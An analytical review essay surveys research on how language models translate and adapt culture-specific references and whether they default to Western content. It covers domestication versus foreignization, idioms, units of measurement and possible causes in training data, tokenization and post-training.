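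The whole emails averaged 1.68 out of 3, where 2 means "mostly good with small issues". GPT-5 scored highest, at 2.10, and Aya Expanse 8B, a small model from Cohere, scored lowest, at 1.09. Among the phrases that the raters scored separately, holidays averaged 2.20, cultural concepts 2.19, idioms 1.65 and puns 1.45.

The holiday score measures quality and doesn't record whether the model kept the holiday or replaced it. For example, a model translating "Valentine's Day" for Brazil might use *Dia dos Namorados*, the Brazilian day for couples. The name is a natural local equivalent, but that holiday is on 12 June, so the February offer now seems to be for June. Another email advertises swimwear for Labor Day, which is in September in the United States but on 1 May in Mexico, so a literal Spanish translation also changes the date. Either translation could earn a 3 from a rater who likes the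 wording or a 1 from a rater who notices the date.

The raters marked phrases that a model had left in English, most often idioms. Keeping the English words is weak evidence of cultural preference, because a model that leaves "the cat's pajamas" in English has probably failed to find a translation.

Van Doren and colleagues conclude that a persistent gap separates grammatical adequacy from cultural resonance, but their raters never scored grammar on its own. Of the four scores for whole emails, suitability for the audience was the highest for all seven models, averaging 2.02 compared with 1.79 for faithfulness to the content. The low scores for idioms and puns support the narrower conclusion that the models are bad at wordplay and figurative language.

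The comparison between languages doesn't point to a Western default either. In the researchers' statistical model of the phrase ratings, Mandarin for Taiwan ranked first and Hindi last, with Dutch near the bottom, between Arabic and Urdu. If unfamiliar American references were the main problem, Dutch readers should have been among the most satisfied. This is weak evidence, because different people rated each language, and the only statistically significant differences were between Mandarin and some of the others.

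All four authors work for Appen, which sells training data to AI developers and would profit if developers followed the paper's recommendation to use "culturally informed training data." The ratings may well be sound despite this. The paper calls one model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the main text and Claude Sonnet 4 in the appendix, so it is unclear which version received the second-highest score, 1.97.

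### Staying close to the source

A test on novels gives a better idea of what models do when nobody specifies a strategy. Yuan and colleagues collected 1,470 sentences in 12 translation directions among English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. Their sources include *The Great Gatsby*, *Anna Karenina*, *Don Quixote* and Kawabata's *The Old Capital*. Their April 2026 paper tests models including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.2.

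The researchers compared two translation strategies that Newmark distinguished. Semantic translation stays close to the wording and meaning of the source, while communicative translation aims for a text that reads naturally and suits its new readers. Each model translated the sentences three times, once without being given a strategy, once when told to translate semantically and once when told to translate communicatively. The researchers then measured how similar the versions were. For most models, the version translated without a strategy was closer to the semantic version than to the communicative one, even when they varied the randomness of the output.

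This suggests that models change little unless told to. The evidence about cultural references is less direct, because the measure compares whole sentences. The communicative instruction also allows rewording, so translations made with it would differ from the default even if every cultural reference stayed the same.

Yuan and colleagues also had GPT-5-nano score the translations from 1 to 7. The table shows the average change in score when a model received an instruction. The averages cover 11 models, one of them tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

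| Quality rated | Told to suit the reader | Told to stay close to the source |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | +0.14 | −0.13 |
| Same effect as the original | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| Cultural adaptation | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Accuracy of cultural items | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| Fidelity | −0.10 | 0.00 |

Translations meant to stay close to the source were stiffer than the default ones but no more faithful, which fits the finding that models already stay close to the source by default. Translations meant to suit the reader were more natural but lost some of the meaning. GPT-4o's naturalness score rose the most, from 4.61 to 4.94.

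On average, the cultural adaptation score barely changed, although the communicative prompt explicitly told the models to adapt culture-specific items. Yuan and colleagues report that the score improved for most models, and it rose in seven of the 12 cases but fell in the other five. The models may have adapted more items without scoring higher, because the judge could already give full marks for a standard translation.

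A preference for the source keeps Gatsby's world American in Chinese and *The Old Capital* Japanese in English. A model with a strong Western default would treat the two novels differently. The paper reports the similarity results by model and not by translation direction, so this comparison remains to be done.

### Knowing an idiom and mistranslating it

Sometimes a model loses a cultural reference even though it can recognise the right translation. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o write a multiple-choice question about each culture-specific item, with one correct translation and three wrong ones. Seven open models answered the questions, and the researchers compared the answers with the models' earlier translations.

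One Chinese sentence describes women as having a single *xīnyǎn* (literally "heart-eye"), which here means that they are stubborn. The model correctly chose "stubbornness" over "eyes in one's heart", "inner wisdom" and "mind's eye", but when it translated the sentence, it wrote that women "are all heart-eyed".

Models translated a sentence better on average when they had answered every question about it correctly. For Qwen2.5-72B, cultural items scored 5.11 for accuracy in those sentences and 4.52 in the others. But models still translated some of these sentences badly, which Yuan and colleagues call a gap between knowledge and its application.

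The test probably overstates the models' knowledge. Picking the right answer from four is easier than producing it, and random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The wrong answers also had to be clearly incompatible with the context, which makes them easier to rule out. Still, the "heart-eyed" mistake is revealing because the model followed the Chinese characters too closely rather than falling back on a familiar Western phrase.

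Yuan and colleagues also tried a two-stage procedure that draws on the model's knowledge before it translates. On items within the models' knowledge, this raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy score from 4.89 to 5.21 but did not improve the score of the smaller Llama-3 8B. Larger models may be better at using the knowledge drawn out in the first stage.

### A Chinese novel in Japanese

*On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (Wang and Di, 2026) reports the opposite preference in translations of the 18th-century Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. Wang and Di chose 500 short passages with a lot of cultural content, 100 each for ecology, religion, material objects, language and society. Eight models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, translated them into Japanese, the only target language. Sixteen Chinese and Japanese students and professors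 rated the translations.

Wang and Di found that more than 80% of each model's translations used either domestication or foreignization alone, and that domestication was clearly more common. Models that reason step by step domesticated more than the others.

In one passage, a character complains that a man has become a *xiāng bōbo*, a fragrant steamed bun, and that nobody can get hold of him. The phrase means he is very popular. Itō Sōhei's published Japanese translation keeps the bun and explains in brackets that it refers to a popular person. All eight models dropped the bun. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used *hippari-dako*, a Japanese idiom for someone everyone is trying to pull their way, and DeepSeek-R1 used a similar idiom. The other five used plain descriptions, such as "a popular person".

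The three idioms are Japanese, and the five descriptions belong to no particular culture. In this example, the models adapted the text for its Japanese readers. If they had favoured Western references, one of them might have written that the man was "selling like hot cakes". A preference for domestication into Japanese is therefore not evidence of a Western default, and if anything it is slight evidence against one.

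Whether domestication is a fault depends on the reader. Wang and Di regard it as a loss of Chinese culture, and the raters scored Itō's version well above the models' average, at 4.27 out of 5 compared with 3.64. But for the readability of the Japanese alone, the students gave Itō 3.70 and preferred some of the machine translations, while the professors gave him 4.52. In interviews, the professors said a classic should sound like one, even if this makes it harder to read. The Chinese raters also cared more about faithfulness to the source culture, while the Japanese raters cared more about what sounded appropriate in Japanese.

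Figurative language was harder to translate than concrete things in both the novels and the marketing emails. The models averaged 3.47 on Wang and Di's language category, which includes proverbs and allusions, and 3.87 on material objects. In Yuan and colleagues' test, idioms and other "language symbols" scored 4.39 for accuracy, compared with 5.03 for places and natural features. Social customs were also difficult in both studies of novels, whereas holidays were the easiest phrases in the emails. The categories differ, though. Social customs in *Dream of the Red Chamber* include forms of address that depend on the characters' exact relative rank, a difficulty that a mention of Valentine's Day in an email doesn't pose.

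### Soviet comedies in English

Russian speakers still quote many lines from older Soviet comedies. Someone unsure about a business deal might say "vague doubts are tormenting me," a theatrical line from a famous film that makes people laugh. A translator who treats such a line as ordinary dialogue can lose the joke even if every word is correct.

In *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect*, Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026) tested models on five of these films, released between 1956 and 1982. They took 71 lines from an online poll in which hundreds of people named their favourite quotations. The models translated the complete subtitles of all five films into English, and also translated one film's into Galician and Spanish. The study appeared in November, and its newest models, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, are more recent than any in the studies of novels or marketing emails.

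The researchers had models translate with no help, with a list of the famous lines, or with that list and a short analysis of why each line was difficult. A language model drafted these analyses, and a human expert corrected them until they were specific and plausible. In another condition, the model searched the web for the famous lines and wrote its own analysis.

In a kindergarten play in *Gentlemen of Fortune*, the kindergarten's director, dressed as a wolf, introduces himself with a rhyming boast about how well he knows piglets. Without help, Claude Opus 5.5 translated the boast accurately but without a rhyme. With the analysis, it rhymed "gruff" with "I know my stuff". The human-approved English version doesn't rhyme, and Zamaraeva and colleagues say a professional translator would be glad to have the model's suggestion.

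The analysis helped the older models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, only modestly. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 gained more, and in human evaluation GPT-6 Sol came close to the approved translations on most of the films. The models' own analyses helped less than the human-checked ones. With web search, the models found most but not all of the famous lines.

The improvement may be smaller than it appears. The automatic judge receives the same analysis as the translating model and scores each line by what that analysis identifies as important, so the model has already seen part of the marking scheme. The human ratings are not fully independent either, because the researcher who judged the English translations had also approved the analyses and the reference translations. The new rhyme is still a real improvement, since it doesn't appear in the reference.

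This result seems to conflict with the "heart-eyed" example, in which a model had the answer but didn't use it. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that both can be true. A multiple-choice question about an idiom already identifies the words that matter. In a film with thousands of lines, the model has to pick out the important ones itself, which seems to be harder for current models than using an explanation.

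The films can't reveal a Western default, because all three target languages are Western European. The scoring rules even allow a translator to replace a name with another that serves the same purpose for the new audience. If a line mentioned Kutuzov, the Russian general who fought Napoleon, an English subtitle could replace him with the British admiral Nelson without losing a point, provided the joke still worked. That would be ordinary domestication, but the same change in a subtitle for Japan would be much harder to defend.

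Even deciding what is Russian in these films can be difficult. The kindergarten director calls himself a wicked, scary grey wolf, and in the approved English version he becomes "the Big Bad Wolf". The scene comes just after a Russian version of the song "Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?", so the Western reference was already in the original. Someone counting replaced references might still record the translation as a Western insertion.

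The study also shows why a translation can score well on ordinary measures of quality even if it handles cultural references badly. Zamaraeva and colleagues compared several automatic scores with a human ranking of GPT-6 Sol's translations under six conditions. The score for the famous lines alone had an average correlation of 0.80 with the human ranking. Four scores for the complete subtitles had average correlations between −0.31 and −0.18, so they were no use for this purpose. Each film has only 8 to 23 of the famous lines, too few to have much effect on an average for the complete subtitles. Similarly, all four of Wang and Di's automatic scores for single passages from the Chinese novel were only very weakly related to the human scores.

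### River records and restaurant menus

Two other studies of Chinese texts deal more directly with keeping and replacing terms. *YRC-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses old records about the Yellow River, written in Classical Chinese, that describe dykes, officials, taxes and rituals. Experts translated the records into nine languages and prepared two versions for the cultural terms. One version keeps the Chinese term, for example by spelling it in the target language's script, and the other replaces it with a description or a rough equivalent. The researchers could then check how often a model kept the original term.

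When models translated directly from Classical Chinese, they kept few of the cultural terms. Huang and colleagues say the models usually domesticated too much or left the meaning out. The models kept a much larger share of the terms when they also received a human expert's explanation in modern Chinese.

That improvement suggests that the model had misread the Classical Chinese, which is a simpler explanation than a preference for the readers' culture. Classical Chinese is terse and often leaves out the subject of a sentence. If a model doesn't recognise two characters as an official's title, it can't keep the title. When the modern version makes the title clear, the model keeps it. If the model had been changing the text to make it easier for foreign readers, a clearer source would not have stopped it from doing so.

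When the researchers also asked the models to write the modern Chinese explanation themselves before translating, overall translation quality improved only slightly and inconsistently. Similarly, the film study found that analyses corrected and approved by a human expert helped more than those the models produced on their own. Both results suggest that understanding the source is the harder part of the work.

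"Domestication" is also a very broad term in this study, since the replacement may be just a description. If a model turns the name of an ancient kind of dyke into "a river embankment", it removes a Chinese term without adding a Western one, which Davies calls globalisation.

Menus have the opposite problem. In *Cultural Adaptation of Menus*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) say that Google Translate and ChatGPT 3.5 translated names such as "ants climbing a tree" too literally. The dish has this name in Chinese because its minced pork looks like ants on branches of vermicelli. The researchers collected 4,275 Chinese and English dish names from Chinese restaurants in Britain. They classified 2,272 as containing a culture-specific item, and 120 of those as highly figurative. Both systems are now old, so the paper is mainly useful as a record of their errors.

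A good menu may have to drop the ants from "ants climbing a tree" so that diners know the dish contains pork. According to earlier research that Zhang and colleagues cite, human translators of Chinese dish names most often replace the name with an explanation of its meaning. But some literal translations are in common use, such as "Buddha jumps over the wall" for a rich seafood soup. Zhang and colleagues accept both that name and a version that lists the abalone and fish maw in the soup.

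### Why do the studies disagree?

At first sight, these studies contradict each other.

| Study | Direction | Text | Reported tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 12 directions among five languages | Sentences from novels | Close to the source |
| Wang and Di | Chinese to Japanese | Cultural passages from one novel | Domestication |
| Zamaraeva and colleagues | Russian to English, Galician and Spanish | Famous film lines | Fluent but often flat |
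| Huang and colleagues | Classical Chinese to nine languages | Historical records | Terms replaced or lost |
| Zhang and colleagues | Chinese to English | Dish names | Too literal |

Much of the conflict comes from the labels, and the two studies could report opposite tendencies from identical translations. For example, a model might write that the man who became a fragrant steamed bun is popular again and that everybody wants him, which keeps the meaning but loses the image. Wang and Di count this as domestication, because their definition includes making an expression more general. By Yuan and colleagues' measure, the same translation could look like a semantic one, since it says what the source says and adds nothing.

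They also look at different amounts of text. Most words in a whole sentence from a novel have an obvious translation, and a model that uses it will seem close to the source. Wang and Di selected short passages for their cultural difficulty. A literal translation of these passages often makes no sense, so the model has to use a local idiom, a plain description or an explanation instead.

The instructions also matter. Yuan and colleagues told the models to output only the translation, which rules out a translator's note, although a model could still work a few words of explanation into the sentence. The prompt for the marketing emails named a country, which gives a model at least some reason to adapt. The communicative prompt explicitly asked for cultural adaptation, and it changed the wording more than the default did.

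A translator's options depend on the language pair. Chinese and Japanese share many characters and religious ideas, so a translator can often keep a Chinese term in Japanese or use a closely related one. Wang and Di give the example of the Chinese underworld, which Itō translates as the court of Enma, the king who judges the dead in both traditions. English has no such figure, so an English translator may have to choose between an unfamiliar name and a misleading one, such as Hades.

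What counts as too literal depends on the purpose of the text. A reader of a classic novel may enjoy a strange image and a note that explains it, but film subtitles have no room for notes, and a joke that needs one doesn't work. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tang and colleagues of culture-specific items in film subtitles, in which ChatGPT and DeepSeek stayed close to the source where human subtitlers generalised, rewrote or deleted. Staying close to the source would be less of a fault in an academic edition of the same script.

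Models show no single default strategy in these results. They often translate ordinary sentences closely. When they reach a difficult phrase, they may translate it word for word, replace it with a local idiom or reduce it to a plain description. None of these strategies favours the West in particular, although any of them can damage a non-Western text.

### Does a third culture creep in?

The clearest evidence of a Western default in translation would be a Western reference that comes from neither the source text's culture nor the readers' culture. For example, a Japanese translation of *Dream of the Red Chamber* might say that a dead character went to Hades, or a Russian translation of a Chinese novel might give a distance in miles. None of these six studies counts how often this happens.

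Three of the studies have material suitable for testing whether models default to Western references. Yuan and colleagues include four translation directions between Chinese and either Japanese or Russian, with 463 source sentences in total. Wang and Di have 4,000 machine translations from Chinese into Japanese. Huang and colleagues' nine target languages include Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Arabic and Russian. But the researchers scored these translations for quality, or recorded whether a term was preserved, without noting which culture a replacement came from.

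The quality scores show no obvious problem. GPT-4, for example, averaged 5.34 out of 7 from Chinese into Japanese and 5.33 from English into Chinese. But a few Western insertions would hardly change these averages, so the translations could still contain some.

Units of measurement would be a good place to look for Western insertions. Yuan and colleagues found recurring mistakes with units in some of the worst translations by strong models, but they don't say which units the models used. Their scoring guide includes an invented example in which a Chinese distance of ten *li*, about five kilometres, becomes "ten miles" in English. In a Japanese or Russian translation, the same mistake would be a Western insertion as well as a factual error.

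A proper count would have to exclude ordinary loanwords. Japanese has borrowed thousands of words from English, and a model that uses *tēburu*, the ordinary word for a table, hasn't brought in anything foreign. The researchers would also need human translations of the same passages for comparison, since a human translator might sometimes choose a Western phrase that Japanese readers know well.

Such insertions may be rare. The source text names the festival or the food, so the model doesn't have to invent one, and the published translations of the steamed bun contain nothing Western. But those are eight versions of one phrase, which is very little evidence of how often a third culture appears in a whole novel.

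## Why would a model fall back on Western references?

Researchers have proposed five explanations, which could all be true at once. A model may learn from text that is mostly about the West, whatever language it is in. It may fail to recognise local items because of how they are written in a given language. It may process other languages through something close to English. The later training that turns it into an assistant may push it towards American answers. Or it may know the local reference but not use it.

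The best way to test a possible cause is to change it and see whether the model's answers change. Researchers have done this with training text, models' internal states and prompts. The evidence about written forms is correlational, and that about later training comes mostly from comparing datasets and released models.

### Arabic text about the West

Naous and colleagues suggest that even models trained only on Arabic did badly on their bias test because Arabic texts can be about Western topics, such as baseball. To find out where the Western content comes from, they compared six collections of Arabic text that developers often use: two of local news, one of international news, a crawl of the web, Wikipedia, and 60 million tweets.

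The researchers trained a 4-gram model on each collection. This kind of model only counts how often a word follows the three words before it, so any bias in it comes directly from the text. They then gave each model the sentences with an Arab setting and calculated its Cultural Bias Score. The model trained on Wikipedia leaned most towards Western references, followed by those trained on international news and the web crawl. The models trained on local news and tweets leaned least. Many of Wikipedia's Arabic articles are about Western subjects, yet developers tend to treat Wikipedia as one of their best sources.

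The ranking is plausible, but the test has limitations. The sentences came from Twitter, which probably helped the model trained on tweets. A 4-gram model uses so little context that it often leaves out the word that makes the setting Arab. It also gives zero probability to any sequence absent from its training text, and the score counts ties as wins for the Arab item. A collection that mentions neither beer nor jallab in the right kind of sentence will therefore look less Western than it is. The comparison also doesn't show what a large model would learn from each source. That would require training otherwise identical large models on the six collections.

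### What translation carries over

The high score of the web crawl surprised Naous and colleagues. They cite earlier research showing that a large fraction of the text on the web was machine-translated, and suggest that Western content reached Arabic that way. They did not test this idea. For example, an American site might publish a recipe for Thanksgiving turkey, and somebody might run it through a translation program to attract readers in other languages. A crawler would collect the Arabic version, and a filter that checks only the language would let it through. The model would then learn from Arabic text to associate holiday dinners with turkey and pumpkin pie.

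A large number of translations from English would bring many American references into Arabic, even if every translation were faithful. A translated recipe, for example, should keep its turkey.

Some developers now train models on translated text on purpose, because most languages have too little good text. Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSynt/MT*, translated about 155 million English web pages into 36 languages, mostly European. They warn that the names, places and idioms in the translations remain tied to English. They also trained small models from scratch, some on translations and some on pages originally written in the language. On standard tests in five languages, a model trained on translations scored about 15% higher than one trained on the same amount of native text. On Norwegian tasks about idioms and local knowledge, the model trained on native text scored higher.

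This is an intervention, since the researchers changed the training text and kept the model's design fixed. But the comparison is less clean because the native pages also came from a different crawl with different quality filters, and the researchers trained each model only once. The result shows that models learn less about a particular place from translated text, but since Norway is itself a Western country, this isn't quite evidence that they learn a preference for the West.

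In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025), a model trained on translated text scored 48.84 on questions about Indonesian culture. After further training that included a limited amount of ordinary web text, it scored 57.61, though some of the gain may come from the extra training itself. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025), which covers Indonesian and Tamil, also reports that models trained on translations need more text originally written in those languages for tasks that depend on cultural nuance, such as detecting toxic language. These studies measured local knowledge. A model that knows little about Indonesian holidays presumably has to use other references, but the studies didn't check whether those were Western ones such as Thanksgiving.

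### A dish called "flipped"

*Makloube* is an Arab dish of rice, meat and vegetables that the cook turns upside down to serve. Its name is also the ordinary Arabic adjective for "flipped". "Lasagne", a foreign word written in Arabic letters, has no second meaning in Arabic. A model could therefore handle lasagne better than *makloube* even if it had no bias toward Western food.

*On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* tests this idea with CAMeL-2, a collection of 58,086 Arab and Western items in both Arabic and English. In the main task, a model reads a short passage and picks out the dish, place or name in it. The passages and items are the same in both languages. The table shows how often Llama 3.3 70B, released in late 2024, answered correctly.

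| Type of item | Arab items, in Arabic | Western items, in Arabic | Arab items, in English | Western items, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 81% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Women's names | 63% | 77% | 100% | 99% |
| Sports clubs | 69% | 79% | 93% | 96% |
| Food | 84% | 85% | 96% | 98% |
| Drinks | 83% | 78% | 99% | 98% |

The gap between Arab and Western items nearly disappears in English. In Arabic, it is large for places, women's names and sports clubs. It is less than one point for food and men's names, which the table leaves out, and the model did better on Arab drinks than Western ones. But XLM-R, an older model that the researchers trained to label such items, showed a gap of about ten points for food and drinks.

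Naous and Xu then looked for features of words that are associated with model failures, starting with frequency. They counted how often each item appears in mC4, a public collection of web text, because the developers of most of these models don't release their training data. Surprisingly, the models did best on items that appear between about a thousand and a hundred thousand times, not on the most common ones. They did worse on very rare items and, in Arabic, much worse on items that appear more than a million times.

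Many of those very common items are also everyday words. For example, one Arabic place name means "proposed". Among frequent Arab place names, the largest models recognised nearly 90% of those with a single meaning but only about 70% of those with several. An Arabic name can also resemble a word in another language. Persian, Urdu and several other languages use the Arabic script, and the Arabic spelling of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane is close to the Persian word for "weight". Models did worse on Arab items whose spelling appeared more often in these other languages.

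The last feature is how the model splits up words. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into units before the model processes it, usually keeping common words whole. Accuracy was lowest for place names that stayed whole, especially if the word had another meaning. This may be because the word for "flipped" and the name of the dish reach the model as the same unit. Models with very large Arabic vocabularies, which keep more words whole, did worst on such names, but those models also differ in size, age and training text.

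This evidence is all correlational. Nobody changed a model's tokenizer, or spelled *makloube* unambiguously, to see whether the gap closed. Comparing the same items in two languages does rule out the explanation that the models have no knowledge of the Arab ones. The task also mostly tests recognition. Ambiguous words can explain why a model misses an Arab dish in a passage, but not why ChatGPT included Thanksgiving in a list of holidays it wrote in Arabic.

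The researchers also repeated the fill-in-the-blank test in English, and models chose Western items less often than they had in Arabic. For names and places, the bias score fell as low as 15% to 30%. If English text were simply a source of Western content, bias scores should have been higher in English. Perhaps models understand the clues in the sentence better in English. Food and drink were the exception, with high scores in both languages, so something other than Arabic spelling must explain those scores.

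*The Masked Advantage* (2026) supports the idea that weak reading skill in a local language can keep a model from using what it knows about the local culture. It compares about 80 models on questions that depend on culture and questions that don't, in English and in the local language, for 13 places. The questions that don't depend on culture show how much worse a model performs in the local language overall. After subtracting that difference, the study finds that models nearly always draw on local knowledge better when asked in the local language. The raw scores often hide this advantage because the models are weaker in that language.

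### English in the middle

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and only the last is meant to produce a word. A technique called the logit lens converts the output of an earlier layer into a word, which shows roughly what the model is closest to at that point. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) applies it to four open models writing in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. As Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the middle layers before the model wrote *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. Small grammatical words such as *du* did not appear in English first.

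How often this happened depended on the model. Of the words Gemma 2 27B wrote in Mandarin, 71% passed through English, compared with 41% for Aya 23 35B, which was trained on 23 languages. Schut and colleagues also added a pattern of activity to a model while it was writing, to push it towards a topic such as animals. Patterns taken from English sentences generally worked better than patterns taken from the language the model was writing in. If the model stored the topic in the same form for every language, the language the pattern came from shouldn't have mattered.

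A model that works internally in English doesn't have to produce Western content. "Eid", "mutton" and "rupees" all appear in English newspapers in Karachi. A model adapting the story of Emily's grandmother could use all three words internally before writing a good Urdu sentence, and it could just as easily write about Thanksgiving without using English internally. This experiment used words and topics such as animals and thermodynamics, so it doesn't test whether working in English leads to Western content. An earlier study of Llama 2, *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), suggests that the middle layers hold concepts, not English words as such, and that these concepts lean towards English. It leaves open whether that lean affects what a model finally writes.

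*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) reports asking Llama 2, in Japanese, when the school year starts in Japan. The middle layers favoured September, as in America, and the correct month appeared only in layers near the end. In Swallow, a version of Llama 2 with further training in Japanese, the wrong answer appeared in only one layer. So American content can accompany a model's internal use of English, at least in an old model trained mostly on English text. But this was a single question, and the final answer was right.

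*Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) reports the best experiment on this question. Developers often try to make a model process different languages more similarly, so that a fact learned in English is available in Korean. The researchers applied four methods for doing this to a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters. They tested it in six languages on general knowledge questions, whose answers should be the same everywhere, and on questions about daily life whose answers should depend on the language.

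All four methods improved general knowledge on average, and all four reduced accuracy on the questions about daily life. The method with the largest cultural loss gained 1.9 points on general knowledge and lost 3.4 on daily life. Three of the methods involved further training on translated English conversations, so the content of those conversations could have caused the loss. It cannot have caused the loss with the fourth method, which involved no training and only pushed the model's activity towards English while it answered.

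That is causal evidence that moving a model towards English makes it answer fewer questions about local culture correctly. It doesn't show that the new mistakes were American, since a model can get a question about Korean breakfasts wrong without giving an American answer.

Other work suggests that language and culture are at least partly separate inside a model. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) describes switching off small groups of units and measuring how much worse the model then predicts text about each culture. The units that mattered for a culture overlapped with those that mattered for its language, but were largely different. *Language over Content* (2025) finds that the internal path Gemma 2 uses to process a question depends much more on the question's language than on the country it asks about. If the model processed everything through the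 same English pathway, these paths should look more alike across languages.

This explanation may also be out of date for the largest models. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) reports that English made up 89% of Llama 2's training text, and cites work that found concepts shared across languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku. English may matter less inside a model whose training text was more evenly divided among languages.

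### From text predictor to assistant

After first training a model on web text, developers train it further to follow instructions, to give answers people prefer and, more recently, to reason step by step. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) examined how much cultural material the data for each of these stages contains. They had a language model label 5.6 million examples from public datasets as involving culture or not, with culture including food, holidays, customs and values. The table compares one large dataset from each stage. The last column shows the share of examples about maths, based on the study's own counts.

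| Stage | Dataset | Marked as cultural | About maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training | CulturaX | 65% | under 0.1% |
| Following instructions | Dolci Instruct | 12% | 42% |
| Learning preferences | UltraFeedback | 18% | 4% |
| Reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% | 89% |

Sahu and colleagues call this narrowing a funnel. They write that the preference data contains even less culture than the instruction data. It does contain fewer cultural examples, but their share rises from 12% to 18%. Most of the pattern arises because developers fill the later stages with maths problems (last column), few of which contain cultural references.

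The drop from 65% is probably exaggerated. The labelling model read whole documents from the first stage but only the user's request from the later ones, and a long web page is more likely to mention a holiday. People also disagree about what counts as cultural. In English, the model's labels agreed only weakly with the majority view of three human annotators (0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the annotators agreed with one another about as weakly.

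More importantly, "cultural" includes Western culture, so questions about Thanksgiving and Eid both count. India is the most frequently mentioned place in both CulturaX and Dolci, though in the English part of CulturaX, 18% of the cultural documents with an identifiable location are about the United States and 8% are about India. A shortage of cultural examples could weaken a model's knowledge of every country, but it isn't obvious why that would favour America.

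An experiment by Sahu and colleagues counts against the simplest version of their argument, which is that models need more cultural material in later training. The researchers further trained a small multilingual model on only the cultural examples from a translated version of Dolci. Its score rose by 0.2 points on a test of social norms but fell by 0.8 on a test of everyday cultural knowledge and by 5 on maths. They then kept all the examples and added labels for topic, place and type of culture. Compared with the same training without labels, this raised the social norms score by 8 points, although everyday knowledge fell by 1. Both runs used the same amount of cultural material, so the amount can't explain the gain.

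In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of later training more directly by comparing models before and after it. They asked 32 models questions such as "What is the emergency phone number?" in 12 languages without naming a country. They counted how often replies in languages other than English included the American answer, and subtracted how often that answer would be right by coincidence. For instance, the drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States, so answering "21" in Indonesian doesn't show that a model defaults to American answers. American answers appeared in 50% of replies, compared with an expected 26%.

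The researchers could compare about 12 of the open models with and without instruction training. In every family, the trained version gave more American answers, seemingly because it gave more answers altogether. Asked in Korean for "my" international phone code, one model listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. Models whose lists grew most also showed the largest rise in American answers, with a correlation of 0.95.

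Some of this comes from the scoring, which counts any reply that includes the American answer, even beside the right one. A Korean user who gets the right phone code loses very little by also learning that America's is +1. Replies that gave only the American answer were much rarer, at 6.5%. But Mor-Lan and colleagues note that when a model adds a second country for comparison, it keeps using the United States, and that does look like a default. The effect was also much weaker for questions about leisure and culture, at 7 points above coincidence, compared with an average of 24 for all questions. Instruction training may therefore explain American answers to factual questions, such as phone codes, better than it explains American cultural references, such as pumpkin pie.

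### Knowing the unit and not using it

A model may have what it needs and fail to use it, although several of these explanations assume that something is missing. One example is the idiom that a model got right in a quiz and then mistranslated. Veselovsky and colleagues showed this in Gemma 2 9B by changing its internal activity. They measured how that activity differed between prompts that said where the user lives and prompts that didn't, then added the difference while the model processed prompts that didn't. On questions about cities, this raised the share of local answers from 43% to 80%. Subtracting the difference produced more American answers. Adding the difference can't supply the names of Turkish cities, so the model must already have contained them.

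*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tests the same failure in conversation. It uses units of measurement because a country's units are fixed, so there is a right answer. In one conversation, a user mentions buying a thermometer from Fnac, a French shop, and later asks what temperature a thermometer in a photograph shows. The answer should be 40 °C for a French user and 104 °F for an American.

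The researchers wrote such conversations in English for ten countries, covering temperature, distance, speed, room size and price. Each conversation has six versions. Two give no hint of where the user is from, three contain one or two indirect clues, such as a shop or a phone number, and in the last the user names their country, as in "I am from France". The models included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and several sizes of Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL. In separate tasks, each model had to name the user's country and answer the question about the picture.

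With one clue, the best models named the right country about 80% of the time, and with two they were almost perfect. Their choice of units improved much more slowly and remained far less accurate, even though the prompt told them to answer in line with the user's cultural background. When the user stated a country outright, the gap narrowed for every model except Llama 3.2, which apparently couldn't connect countries with units at all.

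Miao and colleagues then changed only the instructions. Letting the models reason before answering helped, but telling them to work out the user's background first helped much more. With that instruction, the best models chose the right unit at least as often as they had named the right country. The instructions didn't change what the models knew, so a lack of knowledge can't have been the obstacle. The smaller Gemma and Qwen models still fell short when led through the steps, which suggests that they have trouble combining two facts even when told to.

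The mistakes didn't all follow American conventions, however. With no clues about the country, most models declined to guess one, and those that did guess usually said the United States. Yet the models mostly answered in metric units rather than American ones. Only prices followed the American pattern, and Gemini gave them in dollars every time.

How often a term appears online explains only some of the models' choices. In a large collection of web text, "USD" appears about twice as often as all the other currencies in the study combined, which fits the models' use of dollars. But about 70% of the mentions of speed use miles per hour or another imperial unit, and the models still preferred metric.

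Based on the number of conversations for each country and type of unit, a program that always answered in metric units and dollars would be right about 74% of the time. The models started at only 30% to 60%, so either they weren't following that rule consistently or the scoring program missed some of their answers. Even annotators who had lived in the country in question chose suitable units only 91% of the time, and only 75% of the time when the user was American.

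Someone who asks for a story to be adapted for Pakistan names the country, as in the condition where the gap was smallest. A model's failure to use what it knows should therefore matter less in adaptation than in ordinary conversation, though it may still explain details that the request doesn't mention, such as miles or "third-graders".

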